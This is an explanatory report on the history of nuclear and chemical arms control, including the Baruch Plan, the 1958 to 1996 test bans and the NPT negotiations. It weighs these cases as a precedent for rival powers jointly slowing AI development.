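# Nuclear and chemical weapons nonproliferation as a precedent for collectively slowing a dangerous technology

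## What was restrained, and by which agreements

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons, regardless of what existing holders keep. It began in the years after the United States built and used the first atomic bombs in 1945. Two related efforts, arms control and disarmament, developed alongside it. In arms control, states agree to limit the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons they keep. In disarmament, they give up a class of weapon and destroy it. Nearly every state has now promised to do this with chemical weapons. Many of the governments that made these agreements were enemies at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, negotiated nuclear limits while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

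Some people now cite that history to argue that rivals could slow artificial intelligence together, as they did dangerous weapons. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the two superpowers competed for nuclear dominance for decades and still signed arms control deals, supported nonproliferation and set up crisis hotlines. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. He likened one such limit to the Cold War missile caps, which he said "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent" (quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the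 development of AI?* (2026). But Rebecca Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), warned that nuclear analogies were steering AI policy off course.

How much the argument can carry depends on what the agreements restrained, and that was often less than their names suggest.

### One weapon with a bottleneck and one without

The basic design of a nuclear bomb did not stay secret for long. The hard part is producing the fissile material that every nuclear weapon needs, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant, usually a hall of centrifuges, raises that share to between three and five per cent for most power reactors and to about ninety per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates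 it from the spent fuel. Either route requires a large industrial site and usually years of work. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), calls these materials the limiting factor for nuclear weapons and says the plants that produce them need special scrutiny.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

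Scarce material is a weaker constraint than it sounds, though, because the plants that enrich uranium for weapons also enrich it for electricity. A state can build them legally and come, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn" from a weapon. By his count, about two dozen countries keep some such capacity in reserve, and nine have the bomb: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scarcity therefore helps explain why others can verify nuclear restraint, but it explains much less well why so many states that could build weapons have not.

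Chemical weapons have no comparable choke point, because their precursors, the chemicals used to make them, are often ordinary industrial goods. Chlorine, the first lethal gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. Phosgene, which killed more soldiers than chlorine did, is used to make plastics, and one precursor of mustard gas has long been used in inks and dyes. Any country with a modern chemical industry has much of what it needs. Even a Japanese religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo, made the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

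Restraint went further with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons are harder to make. The reason is probably that nuclear weapons are also more useful militarily. A nuclear warhead destroys a city whatever its defenders do, while gas drifts with the wind and does far less to troops with masks and suits. Two cases cannot settle whether difficulty or military value mattered more, but they count against the idea that a technology must be hard to make before rivals will agree to give it up.

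### Five kinds of restraint

Older agreements dealt mostly with conduct in war. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), after 1945 governments began trying to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime too. The agreements since then fall into five kinds, and what each one still allows matters as much as what it forbids.

A ban on use is the oldest and least restrictive kind of restraint. Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states promised not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war, but they could still develop, manufacture and stockpile them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy used gas first, which made their promise closer to a pledge of no first use.

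A limit on testing restrains weapons at an earlier stage, during development. Engineers cannot be sure that a new warhead works without exploding it, especially if the design is advanced. (The Hiroshima bomb was simple enough that its makers used it without a full test.) A state can still keep the warheads it has already proved and build more of them. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was less restrictive still, because it banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each superpower later exploded more devices underground than it had exploded in all its tests before 1963.

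A numerical cap limits how many weapons a country may have but does not restrict those under the limit. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, covered strategic weapons, which have the range to strike the other country's homeland. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own a total of 800 of these launchers, including those out of service. Negotiators added the 800 limit to prevent breakout, in which a country quickly builds up a restricted weapon before others can respond. Breakout remained possible because the treaty did not limit warheads in storage. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles on duty carries one warhead, and about half could carry three. Up to 800 more weapons are available for American bombers, many of them already at bomber bases.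 If both countries loaded as many weapons as they could, which the Federation thinks highly unlikely, each arsenal could nearly double.

The core of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a bar on new holders. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty restrains horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to new holders, but does very little about vertical proliferation, the growth and improvement of existing arsenals. When the Cold War ended, Robichaud notes, the two superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear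 weapons between them.

Abolition is the most far-reaching form of restraint. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, must declare their chemical weapons, destroy them and never make them again. A standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check. The civilian chemical industry still operates, and people still know how to make the agents. Abolition can also be narrow, as in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated only American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and neither country had to destroy the warheads.

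### The agreements and their status

The table gives the year each agreement opened for signature. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The ABM Treaty covered anti-ballistic missiles, which defend against incoming missiles. The table includes it because each side feared that effective defences would push the other to build more warheads to get past them.

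| Agreement | Year | Parties | Kind of restraint | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | About 145 states | Ban on use (chemical and bacteriological weapons) | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | About 125 states, without France or China | Limit on testing (underground tests allowed) | Yes |
| NPT | 1968 | 191 states by the usual count, without India, Israel or Pakistan | Bar on new holders | Yes |
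| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Cap on numbers (missile launchers) | No: expired 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Cap on numbers (missile defences) | No: United States withdrew 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | United States, Soviet Union (signatories) | Cap on numbers (missiles and bombers) | No: never took legal effect |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Abolition of one class of missile | No: United States withdrew 2019 |
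| START I | 1991 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | Cap on numbers (warheads and launchers) | No: expired 2009 |
| CWC | 1993 | 193 states | Abolition | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | More than 180 signatories | Limit on testing (all nuclear explosions) | No: several states whose ratification it needs have held back |
| New START | 2010 | United States, Russia | Cap on numbers (warheads and launchers) | No: expired February 2026 |

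Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and bans an entire class of weapons, but it has no inspectorate.

As the last column shows, four of the five broad multilateral treaties are in force, but none of the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made to limit their own nuclear forces is still in force. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START expired without a successor and that the NPT's 2026 review conference closed without an agreed outcome document. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), Washington and Moscow were not negotiating new limits when New START expired.

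Legal status is only a rough guide to restraint, however. The Federation of American Scientists describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 with no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. But the table has earlier gaps if only agreements legally in force are counted. SALT I expired in 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I entered into force only in 1994. For much of that time, both governments said they would keep to the old limits anyway, so caps with no legal force still provided some restraint. A state can also remain a party to a treaty while violating it.

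### What counts as consolidation

Critics of the precedent suspect that great powers accept limits only when doing so no longer requires them to give up much. This report calls this consolidation, meaning that a power secures its own position before it accepts a limit. It may do so by finishing its tests, building its stockpile or limiting its rivals' access to the technology.

A lead is not enough to make a limit useful to a powerful state; the limit must also preserve, from the day it begins, an advantage the state means to keep. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this secured very little because it had no means short of war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. American intelligence also overestimated how long the lead would last. Robichaud recounts that a report circulated in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and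 the Soviet Union tested one within months. By the end of July 1996, all five nuclear-weapon states had carried out the last tests of their current programmes, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. A ban at that point preserved their advantage because they already had proven designs and a newcomer would not.

Consolidation also differs from giving up a weapon that has lost its value. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention that banned them, after concluding that the country could do without them. A state in that position has no advantage to protect. A state that has consolidated usually keeps maintaining and modernising the weapon within the limit, whereas one that has lost interest scraps it. Some cases combine the two. The United States and Russia could give up chemical weapons more easily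 because they kept nuclear ones, so the lost value of their chemical weapons seems to have depended on nuclear consolidation.

States that have not yet built up their arsenals tend to recognise that limits can lock in other states' lead. France and China both refused the 1963 test ban, when France had only recently begun testing and China was a year away from its first explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said on the day New START expired that China would stay out of nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its nuclear strength was not at the American or Russian level. The same objection has already been raised over AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect Beijing to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,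 Part 2* (2026) proposes coordinating with China while continuing export controls.

### Three questions for the evidence

If the leading powers nearly always consolidated their positions before accepting limits, then they were freezing an existing ranking, and the precedent is less useful to rivals still competing for first place. A clear case of a power stopping while it still had something to gain would be a much more useful precedent.

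A state's restraint under a treaty doesn't prove that the treaty caused it. States choose which treaties to join, and they prefer those that require what they already meant to do. Because of this selection effect, a treaty can get credit for restraint its members would have shown anyway. South Africa, for example, dismantled its six nuclear warheads in 1989 and joined the NPT in 1991, so simply counting the treaty's non-nuclear members would credit it with a decision South Africa made before joining.

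The Geneva Protocol is more than a century old, while New START ran for exactly fifteen years. How long restraint needs to last depends on its purpose. Disarmament fails if it ends, but advocates of pacing AI development mostly want time, and Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. By that measure, a treaty that held for fifteen years and then lapsed could still count as a success, provided that the treaty caused the restraint and that people used the time to reduce the risk.

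## The diplomatic record: international control and test bans, 1946 to 1996

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons came when only one country had any. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The talks ended in 1949 without an agreement. Governments later settled on the smaller aim of limiting tests, which they reached in two steps, in 1963 and 1996. Official papers and the dates of the tests show a good deal about what each power had already secured when it agreed or refused to stop testing.

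### The plan to put atomic energy under the United Nations

The American proposal came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity agency. One of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the view that inspectors alone could not keep national atomic programmes peaceful. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could keep power stations and laboratories, using fuel that the Authority supplied in a "denatured" form, supposedly useless for weapons. (No such form exists, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control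 of Powerful Technology*, point out, though experts believed in it at the time.)

Public ownership had a practical advantage over inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants on their own soil with which to respond.

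The hard part was moving from an American monopoly to international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' work became known, accepted that the monopoly would not last and expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. It left most of the timetable to negotiation, but control of raw materials had to come first. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, theory before practical know-how, and keep its bombs and factories on American soil during the transition. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

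President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the scheme. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which he presented to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but made punishment central. Violators would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The plan also left more mining and refining to private companies.

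The consultants had already assumed something close to the condition about American bombs, so it was not Baruch's alone. Military advisers wanted to go further. Admiral William Leahy, in *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had been shown to work in practice. Leahy argued that having the bomb would help in negotiating those treaties, and few documents of the period state the case for consolidation so openly.

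Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days after Baruch spoke. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko proposed that countries ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Two committees would study how to share scientific information and prevent harmful uses. The veto would stay "in any circumstances". The United States wanted to see control working before it disarmed, but the Soviet Union would not discuss control until the United States had disarmed.

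### Why the plan failed

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

Baruch had spent much of the year fighting over that veto. Several American critics thought it was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. The order of the stages mattered more. The plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have shown Washington what the Soviet Union had before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the plan after the survey, having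 learned a good deal while giving up little.

Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace raised the same problem in a July 1946 letter to Truman (Wallace 1946, in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). He wrote that Moscow had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan would have had Moscow disclose both at the start. Wallace also asked how the atomic tests at Bikini that summer and the continued production of bombs must look to other countries. Truman later asked him to resign.

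A fairer order of stages would not have solved the more basic problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed which Soviet sites to bomb, and some American generals were arguing for a preventive war. Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country in any case.

Soviet documents suggest that Stalin would not have accepted any version of the plan. A commentary in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He also noticed that the Soviet position looked weak without any mention of inspection, and Stalin approved adding some. The concession seems to have been mostly for show, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August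 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko, by then a retired diplomat, was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, though his certainty is weaker evidence than the date of the order.

American support was also weak. The army was shrinking fast, and many officials regarded the bomb as Europe's main defence against Soviet troops. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium deposits to keep it that way. Then news of Soviet atomic spying broke. The historians Craig and Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that the scandal made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust Moscow with any such scheme, according to a review in Times Higher Education.

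Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one or two would not have saved the plan. The failure is therefore weak evidence for any single explanation, including consolidation.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to freeze the American monopoly. The charge is fair for the transition, when the Soviet Union would have stopped work on its bomb while the Americans kept theirs for a period nobody had fixed. It is less fair for the end point, when no country would legally own bombs or the plants to make them. Even then, the United States would have been the only country whose engineers had built a bomb, and would probably have been first to build another if the system broke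 down. The consultants hoped that spreading the plants around the world and sharing knowledge would remove that advantage too, but Stalin had little reason to count on it.

In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, told Truman that American superiority was only momentary. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he warned of a secret arms race and wrote that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less than whether it would then be a willing partner. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. During the negotiations, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

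### A halt without a treaty

A test ban required much less of governments than the Baruch Plan did, since they could keep their weapons. It also had public support. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected and dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Fallout became a worldwide issue, and by January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists calling for an end to testing.

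The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before the Americans were due to begin one. President Eisenhower's science advisers told the White House that spring that a halt after the American series would favour the United States, which would then be ahead. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing from 31 October. The United States fired 37 devices in the seven weeks before that date. The Soviet Union resumed testing and finished in early November, and Britain stopped too.

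Concern about fallout explains why Eisenhower wanted to halt nuclear testing. The wish to consolidate the results of tests already completed better explains the timing, since neither side gave up a test series it had ready.

The halt in testing lasted almost three years without a signed agreement. Negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban but could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, whose tremors can look like those of small earthquakes. In 1958 experts from both blocs had agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and some ships could identify most explosions above about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that this estimate was optimistic, and a physicist showed that a bomb set off in a large cavity would shake the ground far less. The United States asked for more inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government called spying.

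At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not do so. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, with a crisis building over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would start again. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers, objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and on 30 October it set off the largest bomb ever exploded, of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

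The figures below for the two superpowers follow the lists their governments published after the Cold War. Other tallies differ by a few.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain, France and China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
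| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

Despite the moratorium's apparent success in 1959 and 1960, the superpowers carried out 244 tests in the four years from 1959 to 1962, against 210 in the four years before. The moratorium postponed tests more than it prevented them. It may even have made the surge in testing that followed steeper, because designers on both sides kept working and had a backlog of devices to try. But the Berlin crisis might have caused a surge even if no moratorium had begun in 1958.

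### The 1963 treaty

In 1959 Eisenhower had suggested banning only atmospheric tests, and President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Such a ban needed no inspectors, because aircraft could pick up the debris from atmospheric explosions. Khrushchev refused both times but accepted in July 1963, and American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in under two weeks.

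The Soviet Union had carried out 138 tests in the meantime, which fits the consolidation explanation. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming public that same July, which made an understanding with Washington more attractive. These events all fell within two years, and we can't tell from their order how much each contributed to the change.

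The two sides still could not agree on a full ban, although they had come close on the number of inspections. Moscow offered two or three a year and Washington asked for seven. Kennedy probably could not have got a full ban through the Senate anyway. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing if the treaty failed.

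Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty would slow the Soviet Union down and prolong American superiority, because testing underground was more difficult and expensive and the United States had more experience of it. This does not show that superiority was his main concern, since he was trying to win over sceptics and would have made the same speech if he cared mainly about fallout. The United States also gave something up, because the Soviet Union had more experience with very large bombs and the treaty left the Americans no practical way to catch up.

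The treaty's clearest effect was to reduce fallout. The yearly deposit of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that settles on grass and reaches children's bones through milk, peaked in 1963 and then fell steeply. Neither superpower again tested a weapon above about five megatons, because no one could safely contain a much larger explosion underground. It also became much harder to study how nuclear explosions affect radar and missiles in flight.

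The test counts show no slowdown in weapons development. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet Union averaged about 16 a year from 1964 to 1970, almost exactly its average from 1955 to 1958. From the start of 1964 until they stopped testing, the United States carried out 683 tests and the Soviet Union 494. This testing produced, among other things, the small warheads that let one missile strike several targets.

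Even the move underground might owe more to protest than to the treaty. France and China, which did not sign it, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, so such tests were still useful, and the superpowers would probably have continued some of them without the treaty. But France stopped after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice and protest had spread across the Pacific. Public pressure could move a government's tests underground by itself, but it took eleven years longer than the treaty.

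The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also weakened public pressure to end testing. With tests moved underground and less fallout in milk, the movement against testing lost most of its supporters, and the full ban promised in the treaty's preamble took another three decades. A 1974 agreement capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests, a rare case of a superpower halting alone, and invited the United States to follow. President Reagan declined, and the United States continued to test more than a dozen times a year. The Soviet Union resumed testing after eighteen months.

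### The last tests and the comprehensive ban

The five recognised nuclear powers stopped testing one at a time between 1990 and 1996, for different reasons. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and cost and protest explain that halt better than any plan to preserve an advantage. Its main test site was in Kazakhstan, where a mass movement had formed against it. Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Russia inherited a test site in the Arctic but had very little money.

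Congress forced the United States to pause nuclear testing. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992, and days later President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending bill that contained a nine-month moratorium. After the moratorium, the law allowed up to fifteen more tests, mainly for safety and reliability, before a permanent stop in 1996. President Clinton, who took office in January 1993, conducted none of them. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop when the United States did.

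Those unused tests are the best evidence in this history against a strict version of the consolidation argument. The weapons laboratories wanted more tests and the law permitted them, but President Clinton chose not to conduct them. The decision carried little risk, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, more than all other countries combined.

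France fits the consolidation argument much better. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992. Jacques Chirac succeeded him in May 1995, while negotiators in Geneva were working on a comprehensive ban, and within a month he announced a final series of tests in French Polynesia. France wanted to confirm the design of a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer models. Riots broke out in Tahiti, and shoppers boycotted French wine. Chirac had planned eight tests but stopped after six, in January 1996, possibly because of the protests. France then closed the site and supported a complete ban.

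China tested six times during the negotiations for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, most likely to perfect smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. Its last test was on 29 July 1996, and it announced a moratorium to begin the next day. The treaty opened for signature eight weeks later.

In both countries the approaching treaty worked as a deadline. It seems to have prompted tests that might otherwise have come later or not at all, and then to have helped end testing. Comparing the number of tests before and after 1996 would therefore overstate the treaty's restraining effect, because the treaty may have prompted some of the earlier tests, and because the American, Russian and British halts began years before it. Non-nuclear states also had some influence. When they agreed in 1995 to make the NPT permanent, they secured a promise of a test ban by 1996.

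The nuclear powers could accept a complete test ban partly because they had found a way to maintain their weapons without nuclear tests. Congress set up the American programme, known as stockpile stewardship, in 1993, and Clinton promised the laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for it. Engineers take ageing warheads apart and examine them. X-ray machines photograph mock implosions, with another metal in place of the plutonium. In subcritical experiments, scientists use ordinary explosives to squeeze real plutonium, in amounts or shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Giant lasers compress pellets of fusion fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb. The results go into computer models of a whole explosion. France built a similar programme around a laser near Bordeaux, and Russia and China have pursued the same kind of work.

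All these models need checking against real explosions. The United States had records of more than a thousand, China had records of 45, and a new nuclear state would have none. Modeling therefore works best as a substitute for testing in the states that have tested most. But it gives much less assurance that a radically new warhead would work, so the ban also limited the established powers.

India objected to this arrangement. Its negotiators wanted the ban to cover laboratory work that could improve weapons, and wanted a commitment to disarmament by a set date. When they got neither, India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

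### What the archives can and cannot settle

The record reveals more about American motives than Soviet or Chinese ones. Historians can read what Leahy advised and what Eisenhower's scientists calculated, often in documents from within days of the decision. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they concentrate on the United States because there is much less historical work on the Soviet side. Stalin's cables fill part of the gap, but they deal largely with how to present the Soviet case at the United Nations. China's records on its decision to stop testing in 1996 are mostly closed, so accounts of its reasons rely on the dates of its tests and its diplomats' public statements.

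Better archives would not settle what would have happened without the agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the years around 1946 as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They can imagine international control succeeding only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or where the United States and the Soviet Union had been equals in both nuclear and conventional forces. The test bans pose the same problem. Although McNamara's papers can show that he expected the 1963 treaty to preserve an American lead, we cannot learn from any document how many bombs the superpowers would have set off in the air if Khrushchev had refused a third time.

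## The diplomatic record: how the NPT was made

The 1963 test ban was too weak to stop new countries from building the bomb, and American officials expected many to try. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, Kennedy drew on a secret study in which McNamara expected eight new nuclear states within ten years, including Sweden, Australia and Israel.

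China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. A month earlier, President Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. They worried less about China's first few bombs than about other countries building their own. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, wrote in *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that at least three or four more states could decide to build a bomb and be confident of succeeding.

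### The Gilpatric Committee

That November Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what the United States should do. Officials disagreed about whether they could stop the spread at all, and some thought an Indian or Japanese bomb might be a useful counterweight to China's. In its unanimous report of January 1965 (*Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, Office of the Historian), the committee warned that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and then nobody could expect West Germany to abstain. The committee also warned that with each new nuclear power, "our diplomatic and military influence would wane".

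The committee wanted a treaty as soon as possible and "strong pressure" on seven countries to join it: West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden. It recommended that officials prepare economic penalties severe enough to reverse a decision to build the bomb. It also proposed offering India inducements, such as protection against nuclear attack, scientific projects to give it prestige and support for a larger role at the United Nations. Israel would lose American assurances if it acquired nuclear weapons.

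The members doubted that pressure alone could indefinitely keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons while the superpowers raced to build more. They therefore also proposed an end to making fissile material for weapons, and a freeze on missiles and bombers followed by cuts of perhaps 30 per cent. Johnson kept the report secret and never issued the directive the committee had drafted. The treaty became American policy anyway, but no agreement cut the two superpowers' nuclear forces until the late 1980s.

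### The German question

The committee could not agree on a plan to give West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear force. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. Under a 1957 arrangement, its forces trained to deliver American warheads, which stayed in American custody unless the president released them in a war. In 1960 the United States suggested going further with a Multilateral Force, later planned as a fleet of surface ships carrying American nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Washington would keep a veto over firing the missiles. The planners hoped that a share in the fleet would keep the West Germans from wanting their own bomb.

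Soviet officials expected the opposite. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, predicted in 1963 that West Germany would first get the fleet's unanimity rule changed to a majority vote, which would remove the American veto. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) recounts that exchange from American records. Another Soviet diplomat said that contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Less than twenty years after the war, few of West Germany's allies liked the idea either. Yet an American intelligence estimate of June 1963 found no sign that West Germany planned an independent nuclear weapon.

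The fleet never had enough support to be built. France lobbied against it, Britain proposed a different force, and the Pentagon thought the missiles were redundant. In December 1964 Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, then leaked the secret order to a newspaper so that Moscow and the plan's supporters in the State Department would notice. McNamara offered the allies a committee for discussing nuclear strategy instead of ships and missiles. By September 1966 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, had accepted that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer".

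### Two drafts become one

The first American draft treaty, of August 1965, banned transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none, which would still have allowed a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet draft, a month later, banned giving such a state any part in the "ownership, control or use" of the weapons. Read strictly, it would have outlawed the 1957 arrangement as well as the fleet. Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House staff, saw that the Soviets might drop their objection to the 1957 arrangement if the Americans gave up the fleet.

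It took them a year to make that trade. In late September 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Foreign Minister Gromyko met in New York, and three diplomats from each side worked on the wording for a week. The final text forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance such as NATO without naming it. It applies to warheads but not to the aircraft and missiles that carry them. The negotiators also agreed that the treaty would not bind anyone once a general war had begun. Johnson reportedly thought there was less than one chance in a hundred that the Soviets would accept the draft.

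Accounts still differ on what the Soviet government accepted about NATO's nuclear arrangements. In April 1967 American negotiators gave the Soviets the same answers they had given their allies, including that the treaty would allow American warheads on allied soil and joint planning for their use. Alberque, who ran NATO's arms control section when he wrote, treats the Soviet silence that followed as consent. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva 2025), a Russian account, describes an agreement to disagree and says Moscow replied that one-sided interpretations would not bind it. The treaty's vague wording helped both governments sign, but it left a dispute that resurfaced in 2014, when Russia began calling NATO's arrangements a violation.

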